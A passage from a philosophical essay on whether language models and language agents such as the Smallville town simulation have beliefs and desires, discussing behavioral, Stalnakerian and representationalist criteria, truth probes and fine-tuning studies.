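Stronger evidence would come from choices that carry consequences. A model that prefers one outcome should bring it about when it can, use different methods in different situations, and give up something it ranks lower to get it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a prompt can produce very different behavior. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own goals. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The second reply is convincing only if it predicts what the model will do next, since almost anything a model writes might please somebody.

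Some differences between models seem systematic. Anthropic summarises a study in which more than 300,000 queries forced models from four companies to trade one value off against another. Each model had its own pattern of priorities. Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's ranking by training it to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. Of the examples here, this is the closest to entering a new destination in the navigation device. To complete the comparison, the model's answers to factual questions would have to stay the same.

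That may be hard to arrange for politics, where opinions about facts and values go together. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports an experiment that trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The training had less effect on questions further from its topics, but it still influenced the models' behavior on a task that measured gender bias.

### The model and the program around it

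Engineers can also build this separation into a system. A *language agent* is a language model inside a larger program that stores its observations and goals as sentences, sends the relevant ones to the model, and carries out the model's plans. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that most theories of belief and desire imply that such agents have both.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a simulated town called Smallville. One of its agents started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act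 in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true, as on the view that Velleman rejects. The agent's behavior fits both definitions, and its conversations would be difficult to explain without mentioning the party.

Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so an agent's behavior has to support a belief and a desire together. Different pairs can fit the same behavior, as they did with the agent that ran past the coin. But in Smallville, an engineer can also edit the agent's written notes and goals. If she changes a note about when the café closes, the agent should move the party to a different time. If she deletes the goal of throwing a party, the agent should not throw one but should still know when the café closes.

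Other philosophers require more than the right behavior. On a *representationalist* view, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann defended a view of this kind for language models but found the evidence that current models have beliefs inconclusive. A strict version would require a model to mark sentences internally as true or false and use these marks in deciding what to write. Truth probes are meant to detect such marks. According to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, Marks and colleagues found that shifting a model's activations in the direction a probe had identified changed which statements the model judged to be true. This is evidence that the model uses the marks. But the marks may not be specific to belief, since one probe classified prompted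 claims as true as readily as implanted ones.

By these standards, the distinction between belief and desire holds for neural networks, but to different degrees for different subjects. Language models seem to keep facts about cakes fairly separate from what they pursue. They are much worse at keeping facts about AI assistants separate from how they behave as assistants, although further training can weaken the connection. The maze network may not have separated the cheese's location from its attraction at all. A surrounding program makes the separation much cleaner, but a language model doesn't need one to treat an oven temperature as a fact.

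The program is only partly responsible for separating an agent's goals from its beliefs. In Smallville, the agent's goals are in the same memory as its observations, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify a desire with a stored sentence of the form "You desire that P". Read literally, the sentence describes the agent, and it guides action only because the program and the language model use it that way. The agents also periodically review their memories and record general conclusions about their own values, so one of them could come to want spaghetti in much the same way as the diner in the Italian village.
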